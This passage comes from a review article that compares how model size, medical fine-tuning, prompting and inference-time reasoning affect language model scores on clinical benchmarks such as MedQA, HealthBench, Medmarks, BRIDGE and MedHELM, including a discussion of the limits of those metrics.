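# Model scale, medical fine-tuning and prompt engineering as drivers of language model performance on clinical tasks

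## The question and the terms it uses

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the likely next fragment. Researchers, companies and hospitals have tried these models on many clinical tasks, including licensing-exam questions, diagnosis, billing codes and patients' messages. A developer who wants better results can use a larger or newer model, train a model further on medical material, write better instructions, let the model reason for longer, or give it documents to consult. The evidence on how much each change helps is mixed, partly because most comparisons make several changes at once.

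For a hospital, this is a purchasing decision. The strongest general models run on their makers' servers, but privacy rules often keep patient records inside the institution. Nananukul and Kejriwal point out in *From Small to Large* (2026) that a clinical team can then often use only a system that runs on the hospital's own machines. Such systems are usually small. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) starts from the same constraint and examines whether medical training in German can bring a small model close to much larger general ones. Cost and response time also matter. In *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026) contrast emergency triage, which needs a reply in under a second, with a consultation on a rare disease, where a minute's wait does no harm.

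### The methods, on one case

MedQA is a collection of exam questions that Jin, Pan and colleagues published in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020). One question describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urinating for three days and recently had unprotected sex on a trip to Cancún. His urine contains white blood cells and tests positive for leukocyte esterase, an enzyme from those cells, but a culture grows nothing. The options for the most likely cause are *Chlamydia trachomatis*, lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis, and the correct answer is chlamydia.

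Pretraining is a model's first training. Developers train the model to predict the next fragment in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce the errors. If that text included enough pages on urinary infections, the model will tend to continue a description like this one with "chlamydia". Model size usually means the number of parameters, so a 4B model has 4 billion. Scale also includes the amount of data and computation used in pretraining. The parameter count can be misleading because some models use only part of themselves at a time. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for any one fragment.

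A general model is trained for all subjects, and the most capable general models at a given date are called frontier models. Medical fine-tuning means any further training of a general model, called the base model, on medical material. In continued pretraining, the model again learns to predict text, this time from medical articles or guidelines. In supervised fine-tuning, it trains on questions paired with good answers, which might include hundreds of patient cases. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* describes Google's MedGemma, which comes in 4B and 27B sizes and uses the general Gemma 3 models of the same sizes as its base models.

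The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers: the instructions, the case and any worked examples. Prompt engineering changes the prompt but not the model's parameters. For instance, Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, told every model that it was a senior physician advising a junior one. A prompt can also ask for a chain of thought, meaning reasoning steps before the answer. Here the model might write that white cells point to inflammation, that the negative culture counts against the common bacteria, and that the recent exposure makes chlamydia likely. Self-consistency generates several chains of thought and takes the most common answer. If four chains out of five end at chlamydia and one at syphilis, the answer is chlamydia.

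Some models reason at length without being prompted to. Developers usually train these reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet some standard, such as a correct final answer. Alibaba made QwQ-32B this way from a general model, Qwen2.5-32B (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *OpenMedEval*). The term "inference-time reasoning" covers all methods that make a model use more computation while answering, whether the extra steps come from the prompt or from training.

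In retrieval, a search program picks passages that seem relevant from a collection of documents and adds them to the prompt. Jin and colleagues assembled 18 medical textbooks for this purpose. For the question about the man with painful urination, the useful passage says that at least a third of men with a chlamydial infection of the urethra have no evident signs of urethritis, though they generally have white cells in the urine and a positive esterase test. When medical experts checked 100 of the English questions against the textbooks, they found enough evidence to answer 88, so even a perfect search of this collection would not find enough evidence for every question.

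### Four kinds of test

Most published results come from exam-style benchmarks, and MedQA is the best known. Its English part has 12,723 questions from real and mock United States licensing exams, split into 10,178 for training, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for testing. The usual version has four options per question, because Jin and colleagues randomly deleted one wrong option from each. The score is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, so random guessing would score about 25%. The best system in 2020 reached 36.7%. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests of September 2026, the two leading models reached 94.7%. A human needs 60% to pass, and human experts score 87%.

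In the clinic nobody supplies four options. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, asks for open answers instead. It consists of 5,000 health conversations, some of a single message and some with several turns, and the model under test writes the next reply. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries helped to develop it. They wrote 48,562 grading criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, by the count in *ClinConsensus* (2026). Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and a model judge, meaning a language model that grades the answers of others, decides whether the reply meets it. The score for conversation *i* is

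$$s_i=\frac{\sum_j z_{ij}\,w_{ij}}{\sum_j \max(0,\,w_{ij})}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the value of criterion *j*, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, who work for the maker of a clinical assistant, give an example of how harsh this scoring can be in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (2025). A clinician describes a haemophilia patient whose blood pressure keeps falling. The reply earns 7 points for mentioning fluids. It doesn't earn the 10 points available for telling the user at once to call for help or the 8 for giving a specific dose, and it loses 10 for never directing the user to emergency help. Its score is −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the official procedure, which keeps negative scores in the average and cuts off only the final mean at 0 and 1.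 Ravichandran and colleagues cut off each answer's score separately, which can raise a model's average but never lower it.

The choice of judge matters even more. *MeditronFO* (2026) compares grades for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with the score OpenAI reported using GPT-4.1 as the judge. One replacement judge gave a score 6.9 points higher, and another gave a score 16.3 points higher. HealthBench scores from different judges are therefore not comparable. Physician grades are also an imperfect standard. In the data behind *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), 94.1% of cases have exactly two physician graders, so no majority can settle a disagreement between them. In *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue that HealthBench's design rewards exhaustive, risk-averse replies and provides little evidence about an assistant that works alongside a clinician.

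Record-based benchmarks use the records of real patients. A note on the man with painful urination might read "27M, dysuria x3d, LE+, cx neg", and the task might be to assign the right billing code. MedHELM includes such a task, and BRIDGE, which *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* summarises, has 87 tasks from real clinical data in nine languages. Such tests are rare because records are private. Bedi and colleagues cite a finding that only 5% of evaluations of language models in healthcare use real record data.

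Studies in clinical care measure what happens when clinicians or patients use a model. Ravichandran and colleagues cite a study by OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic operator Penda Health that reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors when clinicians had an AI assistant.

### Reading the scores

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and 66 after medical training. Its accuracy has risen by 6 percentage points, which is a relative improvement of 10% (6 out of 60). It also makes 15% fewer errors, because its mistakes have fallen from 40 to 34. An author can choose whichever figure looks best. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two medical models improved on their base models by about 17% and 20%. Those are relative gains, so from a starting accuracy of 40% they would be about 7 and 8 percentage points.

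Scores also vary by chance. Nananukul and Kejriwal give a 95% confidence interval of 93.3% to 95.8% for the top MedQA score. On MedBullets, a set of 303 board-preparation questions, a score of 87.8% has an interval of 83.6% to 91.0%, so a two-point lead there is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons with other models that it wins, averaged over benchmarks. In Warner, Grandhi and colleagues' *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, a win counts as 1, a tie as one half and a loss as 0, and benchmarks with more questions count somewhat more. If three models score 90, 89 and 60 on one test, their win rates are 1, 0.5 and 0. Raising the weakest model's score by 28 points, to 88, would leave its win rate at 0, but raising the second model's score by 2 points would increase its win rate from 0.5 to 1. Win rate is therefore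 useful for ranking models but a poor measure of how far apart their scores are. In MedHELM, the best and worst of nine models have win rates of 0.66 and 0.24, but their average scores are 0.75 and 0.67.

### Why a frontier model's lead does not isolate size

When a frontier model beats a small medical model, size may not be the reason. The frontier model is usually also newer, with more and better pretraining data and more elaborate training afterwards, and its training text is more likely to include public exam questions.

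Nananukul and Kejriwal's results for two small models of nearly equal size show how much these other differences can matter. Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024, scores 67.5% on MedQA, while Qwen 3.5 9B, from March 2026, scores 91.9%, a gap of 24.4 points. The gap reflects whatever changed in the twenty months between them. Longer reasoning is probably part of it, since the Qwen model used more than three times as many tokens (the fragments in which models read and write text) over the full set of multiple-choice questions.

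Nananukul and Kejriwal try to isolate the effect of size by comparing a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers. The larger model leads by 8.7 points on average across four benchmarks. They argue that this pairing keeps training method and data roughly constant, but the release dates give some reason to doubt this. In three pairs, both models came out in the same month, and the larger one leads on MedQA by 0.5, 6.4 and 11.4 points. The widest gap, 22.4 points, is between Meta's two models, which are nine months and a model generation apart. Size very likely helps, but it is harder to say how much of the average lead it explains.

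A fair test changes one thing and keeps the rest still.

| Factor | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Parameter count | Model family, generation, training method, prompt |
| Medical training | Whether the base model receives it | Architecture, size, starting parameters, effort spent on prompts |
| Prompt | Instructions and examples | Model version, questions, documents |
| Longer reasoning | Length or number of chains | Model version, questions, documents |
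| Retrieval | Whether documents are in the prompt | Model version, questions, other instructions |

For medical training the fair test is the matched pair: a medical model and its own base model under the same conditions. Many developers have skipped it. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, reviewed the original evaluations of nine medical models or model families. Three had no comparison with the base model, and none had a test of statistical significance. Jeong and colleagues also chose the best prompt for each model separately. One identical prompt for everybody looks fairer, but models react differently to wording, and a prompt that happens to suit the medical model will exaggerate what its training added. (They also use "win rate" in another sense, for the share of pairings in which the medical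 model is significantly better than its base.)

Even a matched pair of models can differ in more than medical training. In *Medmarks*, the medical model Baichuan-M2 beats its base model, Qwen 2.5 32B, but Warner and colleagues caution that only the medical version is a reasoning model. Some of the gain may therefore be unrelated to medicine.

Whether medical fine-tuning appears to help can depend on which models are compared. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues used a model to grade answers to HIV questions from 0 to 5. For reasoning, the frontier model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.03, MedGemma 27B scored 3.87, and its base model, Gemma 3 27B, scored 3.51. Gemini, a general model, scored highest, but MedGemma scored 0.36 higher than its base model, more than twice its 0.16 gap to Gemini. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues warn against reading the frontier model's lead as evidence that medical fine-tuning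 fails.

### A strong and a weak claim

People who say that bigger general models make medical ones unnecessary may mean either of two things. The stronger claim, which is false if taken literally, is that the model with more parameters always does better at clinical work, whatever its training or prompt. Qwen 3.5 9B scores 91.9% on MedQA, while Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, scores 88.8%. In *OpenMedEval*, whose questions are almost all in Chinese, Bi and colleagues found a 14B reasoning model roughly level with very large general ones. If these small models did well because they had better training, then size is not the only factor. The narrower question is how much size adds among models of the same family and generation.

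The weak claim is that general progress usually improves performance more than medical tuning or prompting does. "General progress" means the combined changes in size, data, later training and reasoning ability that come with a new generation of models. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* gives this claim some support. In its tests, Qwen3-8B, a recent general model with no medical tuning, had the highest average score, ahead of medical models that had clearly improved on their own base models. Medprompt, a prompting method, let a general model match or beat medically tuned models on standard benchmarks. This result supports the weak claim only in part, because it is evidence against the need for medical tuning but also evidence that prompting helps.

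The weak claim allows exceptions, but it would be hard to defend if matched pairs regularly showed a larger gain from medical training than from moving to the next generation of general models, or if small models trained for a single clinical task regularly outperformed frontier models at it. The claim also leaves the hospital's decision partly open. If records cannot leave the building, the hospital may be unable to use the frontier model and would then have to choose among the models it can run itself, with or without medical training.

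## Model size and general pretraining across multi-task benchmarks

Among models of the same family and generation, the benefit of size depends partly on pretraining, where the effect of scale is regular enough to fit a formula. Clinical work has no such formula, and the evidence there comes from test suites in which researchers run many models on the same tasks.

### Why larger models predict better

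During pretraining, a model gives a probability to every fragment that might come next. Its loss on one fragment is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that did come next. If *p* was 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and if *p* was 0.25 it is 1.39, so a lower loss means better prediction. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula for the average loss to several hundred models of different sizes:

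$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L* is the average loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the pretraining text. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because language is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect model could not reliably predict whether a doctor's note will continue with "denies fever" or "denies cough". *A* and *α* determine how much loss comes from a limited number of parameters, and how quickly it falls as *N* grows. *B* and *β* do the same for limited text. Researchers estimate all five constants from measured losses, and the values change with the type of model and text.

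A model with few parameters can represent only the more common patterns, so it may treat a rare disease much like the common one it resembles. More parameters allow it to represent the difference, and more text provides enough examples to learn it, since a pattern that occurs only twice is hard to tell from a coincidence. The gains shrink as scale grows. If *α* is 0.3, ten times as many parameters halve the term *A*/*N*^*α*, and the next tenfold increase halves what is left. Extra parameters do not reduce the term *B*/*D*^*β*, which depends on the amount of training text, so a small model trained on a lot of text can predict better than a larger one trained on little.

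A lower loss does not guarantee better clinical answers. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model can lower it by getting better at predicting recipes or computer code. Even in a medical article, most fragments are easy to predict, and the few that carry the diagnosis or the dose hardly affect the average. Accuracy also improves only when the correct answer becomes the most probable option. Suppose that on the question about the man with painful urination, a model gives syphilis a probability of 0.35 and the correct answer, chlamydia, 0.30. Raising chlamydia's probability to 0.34 lowers the loss, but the model still answers wrongly until that probability exceeds 0.35.

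The formula also covers only pretraining. Developers then train most models to follow instructions, and often to reason, which can change clinical scores a great deal without changing *N* or *D*.

### Size tiers in Medmarks

Warner and colleagues published the full Medmarks results in May 2026, covering 61 models in 71 configurations (a configuration is a model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort). A program can check the answers in 19 of the 30 benchmarks, which include licensing-exam questions, diagnosis codes, medical calculations and questions about long, invented patient files. The other 11 require open-ended answers, which language models grade, and only 12 models were tested on them. All the data are public, so others can repeat the tests, but this rules out most hospital records. The newest models tested date from around January 2026, so the ranking does not include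 the frontier models of late 2026.

Small models and medical models failed to follow instructions about answer format more often than other models. Warner and colleagues therefore wrote a grading program that accepts an option's letter, its text or both. Under stricter grading, formatting errors would have accounted for part of any difference in scores between large and small models.

The win rate of model *m* on benchmark *d* is

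$$WR_d(m)=\frac{1}{|M|-1}\sum_{m'\neq m} I(m,m',d)$$

where *M* is the set of all models and *I* is 1, 0.5 or 0 for a win, a tie or a loss. The overall figure is a weighted average in which each benchmark counts in proportion to the logarithm of its number of questions, $n_d$:

$$WR(m)=\frac{\sum_d \log(n_d)\,WR_d(m)}{\sum_d \log(n_d)}$$

Weighting each benchmark by the logarithm of its question count keeps the largest ones from dominating the overall score. HEAD-QA v2, a set of Spanish professional exams, has 12,800 questions but counts only about twice as much as M-ARC, which has 100. On the 19 checkable benchmarks, overall scores range from a little above 0.3 for the weakest small models to 0.663 for Gemini 3 Pro.

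| Tier | Parameters | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | Under 7B | 0.373 |
| Small | 7B to 19B | 0.455 |
| Medium | 20B to 40B | 0.502 |
| Large | Over 40B, but able to run on one machine with eight processors | 0.546 |
| API | Five proprietary models that run on their makers' servers | 0.645 |

These averages don't quite match the paper's full list of win rates, which gives 0.559 for the large tier and 0.637 for the API tier, but the order of the tiers is the same. The tiers differ in more than size, though, because the larger ones contain more reasoning models. The sizes of the API models are also not public.

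The effect of model size depends on the test. On the easy part of MedConceptsQA, which asks about standard diagnosis codes, large models average 0.945 and tiny ones 0.414. These codes are largely arbitrary, so a model has to have memorized what they mean, which may be why size matters so much here. The gap is smaller on the invented patient files, where the answer is in the prompt. Large models average 0.87 on these and tiny ones between 0.57 and 0.70.

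On MedXpertQA, a set of specialist-level questions, the large models score only about 0.14 higher than the tiny ones (roughly 0.29 against 0.15). Warner and colleagues interpret this as diminishing returns from size on very hard problems. They may be right, but the raw gap understates the difference. The questions have about ten options, so guessing would score around 0.10. The large models score about 0.19 above that, nearly four times the tiny models' margin of about 0.05.

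The gaps also depend on which models are in each tier. Sophont's earlier release, *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks*, included 46 models and found a gap of 0.631 on the easy diagnosis codes.

Some models outperform the average of the next size tier up. Qwen3 4B Thinking has a win rate of 0.483 in the paper's table of exceptions and 0.489 in the full list. Both figures are above the average for small models and above Gemma 3 27B (0.461), which has nearly seven times as many parameters. Qwen3 14B Thinking beats the average medium model. Qwen3 30B-A3B Thinking beats the average large model in the table of exceptions, by 0.564 to 0.546, but the two are level at 0.559 in the full list. Conversely, Hermes 4 70B (0.485) scores below the average medium model, and IBM's Granite 4.0H Tiny (0.352) scores below the average tiny model. The three Qwen models all reason at length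 before answering, so their success is evidence that longer reasoning can make up for smaller size.

### Size against medical training in one family

Google's Gemma 3 models allow a cleaner comparison because they belong to one generation and MedGemma uses them as base models. The win rate rises from 0.321 at 4B to 0.461 at 27B, a gain of 0.140. Medical training adds 0.057 at 4B and 0.041 at 27B. The gain from model size is therefore about two and a half times the gain from medical training at 4B, and more than three times the gain at 27B.

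Gemma 3 12B has a win rate of 0.438, which is 0.117 above the 4B model and only 0.023 below the general 27B model. A developer using the 4B model would therefore gain more from moving to 12B than from medical training. For a developer already using the 12B model, most of the benefit of moving to MedGemma 27B would come from its medical training.

In Sophont's earlier release, medical training helped the larger model more, with a gain of 0.052 at 27B and 0.037 at 4B. These figures are therefore not enough to conclude that it generally helps small models more.

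Medmarks includes other matched pairs of a medical model and its base model. The last column of the table below shows the medical model's computing time on the 19 checkable benchmarks divided by the base model's.

| Base model | Medical model | Base win rate | Medical win rate | Change | Ratio of computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 | +0.057 | 8.8 |
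| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B 1.5 | 0.321 | 0.376 | +0.055 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 | +0.041 | 6.5 |
| Ling Flash 2.0 | AntAngelMed | 0.517 | 0.552 | +0.035 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Baichuan-M2 | 0.500 | 0.552 | +0.052 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B Thinking | Baichuan-M3 | 0.603 | 0.598 | −0.005 | 0.6 |

The paper gives inconsistent scores for one of these pairs. Its table of exceptions lists AntAngelMed at 0.489 and Ling Flash at 0.487, which would mean almost no gain from medical training. The higher figures in the paper's text are probably correct, because the full list matches them.

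All five medical models that improved on their base models took at least four times as much computing time. Baichuan-M3, the one that took less time than its base model, scored slightly lower. Warner and colleagues did not tune the software for every model, so these times are only a rough guide to how much each model wrote. They do suggest that some of the gain came from longer answers, and a general model might have achieved that part without medical training. Settings also differed within pairs because Warner and colleagues followed each developer's recommendations. MedGemma always chose the most likely next token, for example, while Gemma 3 sampled with some randomness. Comparing the pairs therefore does not isolate the effect of medical knowledge.

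On open-answer benchmarks, Baichuan-M3 had a higher win rate than its base model (0.568 against 0.516). No other matched pair was tested on these benchmarks. Baichuan-M2 also beat Qwen3 30B-A3B Thinking on them, by 0.476 to 0.413, although it was slightly behind on the checkable benchmarks. Among the frontier models, Gemini 3 Pro ranks first on the checkable benchmarks but eighth of twelve on the open-answer ones, where OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 lead. The open-answer results need some caution because GPT-5 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, was a judge on almost all of those benchmarks.

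Medical training can also weaken a model's other skills. When Warner and colleagues gave models a calculator and a code interpreter for medical calculations, Baichuan-M3 seemed to have lost its base model's ability to use them. It got 77 answers wrong that it had got right without the tools, and in 96% of those cases it never called a tool.

### Size and reasoning effort

OpenAI's gpt-oss models come in two sizes from the same generation, and users can set how long the models reason. This makes them the best models in Medmarks for comparing the effects of size and inference-time reasoning.

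| Reasoning effort | gpt-oss 20B | gpt-oss 120B | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.482 | 0.552 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.520 | 0.577 | 0.06 |
| High | 0.536 | 0.587 | 0.05 |

Going from low to high effort raises the 20B model's score by 0.054 and the 120B model's by 0.034. Even at high effort, the 20B model scores below the 120B model at low effort, and it took 22.2 processor-hours against 2.6. A hospital with enough memory for the larger model would therefore get better results in less computing time by running it at low effort. More effort improved scores on every benchmark except PubMedQA, whose questions are about research abstracts, and a test in which the right answer is "none of the above".

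The models wrote more on questions they got wrong. Warner and colleagues think this is probably because hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. They doubt that long reasoning itself causes the mistakes, since the same models score higher overall when they reason for longer.

Hospitals with limited computer memory can shrink a model by quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. Storing Qwen3 30B-A3B in 8 bits instead of 16 made almost no difference to its performance, while 4 bits caused a small but consistent loss, for example from 0.532 to 0.525 for the version that does not reason at length. This loss is much smaller than the gap between most tiers, so a compressed medium-sized model is usually better than an uncompressed small one that fits in the same memory.

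Small score differences on the suite warrant some caution because some of the questions are flawed. A physician who reviewed samples from four of the exam-style benchmarks found questions with missing images or units, and one whose four answer options were just the letters A, B, C and D.

### Patient notes in nine languages

Medmarks contains few real patient notes. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models, from 0.6B to 671B parameters, on 87 tasks from 59 collections of clinical text. Of these tasks, 68 use hospital notes or case reports and 19 use online consultations. They include finding every drug in a note, predicting whether a patient will die in hospital, assigning diagnosis codes and summarising an admission. There are 35 tasks in English, 16 in Chinese and the rest in seven other languages.

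The overall score runs from 0 to 100 and averages the main measure for each task. Those measures differ, so a score of 44 doesn't mean a model got 44% of its answers right. With instructions but no worked examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash led with 44.8, followed by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o at 44.2. The top scores on individual tasks varied widely, with 87.6 for judging whether one statement follows from another and 9.9 for assigning codes.

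Wu and colleagues found that larger models generally did better, and they conclude that scaling laws persist in clinical tasks. They compared scores and did not fit a formula like the one for pretraining loss. Llama 3.1 shows the trend clearly, with the 8B model scoring 29.0 and the 70B model 39.1. Their chart of DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller variants is a less clear test of size, because the variants are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. Llama 4 Scout is an exception to the trend. It has 109 billion parameters and belongs to a newer generation, but it scores 35.1, almost five points below Llama 3.3 70B.

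Later results suggest that size adds little once a model is fairly large. By April 2026, the public leaderboard for *BRIDGE* (2025), from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, listed 107 models. Google's Gemma 4 31B ranked first when models were given no worked examples. It scored 46.7, ahead of DeepSeek-R1, a model about twenty times its size, and almost seven points above Gemma 3 27B. Three Qwen3 reasoning models of the same generation, with 30, 32 and 235 billion parameters, scored 40.9, 41.0 and 41.6. Gemma therefore gained about ten times as much from a new generation at nearly the same size as Qwen3 did from a sevenfold increase in parameters. This supports the weak claim that general progress matters a great deal, but also shows that parameter count can be a minor part of that progress.

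Medical models did worse in BRIDGE than in Medmarks. MedGemma 27B scored 40.8 against 39.9 for its base model, a lead that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12). HuatuoGPT-o1-72B scored 41.0, slightly below its base model, Qwen2.5-72B (41.6). Medical training lowered the score of the 8B model Llama-3.1-UltraMedical from its base model's 29.0 to 20.2, a drop almost as large as the gain from moving from 8B to 70B. Wu and colleagues also report that several older medical models scored far below newer general ones, but those comparisons don't separate the effect of medical training from that of the base model's age.

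Part of the problem seems to be that the models follow instructions poorly. When the prompt included five randomly chosen worked examples, 91 of the 95 models improved, and some of the largest gains went to medical models. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B rose from 14.2 to 33.1 and Meditron-70B from 15.7 to 32.1. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers had trained such models on too narrow a range of tasks, mostly medical questions, and that the examples compensated for this. If so, testing these models without examples underestimates what they know, but a clinic that used them without examples would still get poor results.

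Including examples in the prompt affected scores more than most differences between large models did. Examples raised DeepSeek-R1's score by 7.2 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 11.7 points, to 55.5, the highest in the study. Chain-of-thought prompts helped only 11 models, and only slightly. Models trained to reason still did well, so the poor result for chain-of-thought prompts is not evidence against reasoning itself.

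### Ranking by clinical task

MedHELM covers a wider range of hospital work. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026) began the journal version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, with a list of 121 tasks that people in healthcare do, then looked for tests to match. The tasks fall into five categories: clinical decisions, clinical notes, communication with patients, research and administration. In a survey, 29 clinicians put 96.7% of the subcategories into the intended category. The suite has 37 benchmarks, including 12 new ones from electronic health records, and 14 of the datasets are private, which keeps them out of training data.

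Three models grade the open answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Their agreement with clinicians was 0.47, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. The models are therefore about as reliable as another clinician would be, but that reliability is low. The check used only 56 answers.

| Model | Win rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
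| o3-mini | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.68 |

All nine models are now old, so the ranking is of little use for choosing one, but it gives some evidence about size. GPT-4o beats GPT-4o mini by 0.21 in win rate but by only 0.03 in average score. The reasoning model o3-mini, which OpenAI marketed as a small model, ties for first place. Bedi and colleagues also ran three much smaller open models, Qwen2.5 7B, Phi-3.5-mini and MedGemma 4B, on the public benchmarks. These did reasonably well on some writing tasks but scored between 0.01 and 0.09 on medical calculations and between 0.19 and 0.41 on the MedBullets exam questions.

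Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked last in MedHELM, but a slightly later version of it had the highest score of any model in BRIDGE when given five worked examples. The two suites differ in their tasks, their prompts and the models compared, and these differences can evidently move a model from one end of a ranking to the other.

### Recall and complex cases

Model size might matter more for difficult clinical work than for recalling facts. *Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this at three levels of difficulty while trying to keep the medical content the same.

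At the lowest level, the models answered ordinary multiple-choice questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance-exam questions. For the middle level, Zhou and colleagues rewrote the same questions so that the options offered fewer clues. A model had to judge whether a statement was true, determine whether the options included the right answer, or check a proposed answer and correct it if necessary. At the highest level, the model received a real hospital patient's history, ordered examinations one at a time and then gave a diagnosis. The score for a correct diagnosis was the fraction of the patient's recorded examinations that the model had ordered, so ordering 30% of them gave a score of 0.3. Scores at the lower two levels are adjusted for guessing, so that 0 is chance performance and 100 is a perfect score.

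| Model | Exam questions (MedQA) | Rewritten questions (MedQA) | Hospital cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.9 | 27.0 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 67.8 | 49.5 | 16.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.3 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.7 | 41.8 | 17.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.0 | 20.9 | 5.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models of around 10B parameters are approaching those above 70B on recall but remain well behind on complex problems, and they recommend larger models for diagnosis and treatment. The scores support only part of this conclusion. On plain exam questions, the small Qwen model still trails the large one by 25 points, a wide gap. The relative gap does widen at the middle level, where Llama 3 8B falls from 59% of the larger model's score to 27%. On the hospital cases it returns to 59%, perhaps because even the large models do badly there.

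A newer generation again makes up for a large difference in size. Qwen2.5 7B beats Llama 2 70B at all three levels with a tenth of the parameters.

The hospital scores understate the models' diagnostic accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 had the best score, 19.4, but it named the right disease in 53.6% of cases and lost most of its credit because it ordered too few examinations. Clinicians also found these cases hard. In a small check with 100 samples across the three levels, four clinicians scored 68.8% on the easiest level, 54.2% on the middle level and 23.5% on the hardest.

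Zhou and colleagues also compared eight medical models with their base models. Medical training raised scores by up to 15% at the lower two levels but brought no significant gain on the hospital cases, and some medical models did worse than their base models. Training a model to reason helped at every level. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, scored 81.9 against V3's 72.1 on exam questions, 65.5 against 42.4 on the rewritten questions and 26.5 against 19.4 on the hospital cases.

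### Taking a history

Model size predicts little about how well a model questions patients, which is a different skill from answering questions. In *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models interview a simulated patient before a doctor's appointment. Each model knew the patient's age, sex, height, weight and main complaint, and asked five multiple-choice questions. Another model played the patient, using one of 520 invented profiles that covered 26 diseases. A program counted how many points from diagnostic guidelines the interview had covered, and a second count gave important points double weight. A separate model then tried to make a diagnosis from the interview alone, first with one guess and then with several.

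GPT-4.1 did best, covering 4.82 guideline points and leading to a correct first diagnosis in 74.6% of cases. Human clinicians who did the same interviews covered 4.35 points and reached 68.2%. Among the general models, the larger one often did no better. GPT-4o mini covered slightly more guideline points than GPT-4o (4.46 against 4.39), although GPT-4o's interviews led to more correct diagnoses. In the Qwen2.5 family, only the accuracy of the first diagnosis rose steadily with size. On the other three measures, the 32B model scored below the 7B model, and the 72B model scored above both.

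With 520 profiles, a diagnostic accuracy near 70% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so some of these reversals could be due to chance. GPT-4o mini both simulated the patient and made the diagnosis, which may limit how much a better interviewer can improve accuracy.

MedGemma 4B did better than Qwen2.5 7B on all four measures but fell short of the clinicians on three. Seo and colleagues treat this as a disappointing result for medical training and suggest that the training may have weakened the model's ability to follow instructions on unfamiliar tasks. They did not test MedGemma's base model, Gemma 3 4B, so the result cannot show whether medical training helped or hurt.

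Training on the task made a larger difference than size. Seo and colleagues trained the three Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 interviews that language models had written and clinicians had checked. Before this training, all three did worse than GPT-4.1 and the clinicians. Afterwards, they often beat the clinicians, and the 7B and 32B models matched or passed GPT-4.1 on some measures. The 32B model had been the weakest on most measures and gained the most. The 72B model got slightly worse at including the right disease among several guesses. Seo and colleagues think 3,000 interviews were enough for the smaller models but too few for the largest.

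## Medical training added to a general model

Training on interviews made Seo and colleagues' small models better at interviewing patients. The developers of most medical models hope that training on medical material will improve performance on clinical tasks in general. Whether it does depends on the training method, the material and the base model.

### The methods step by step

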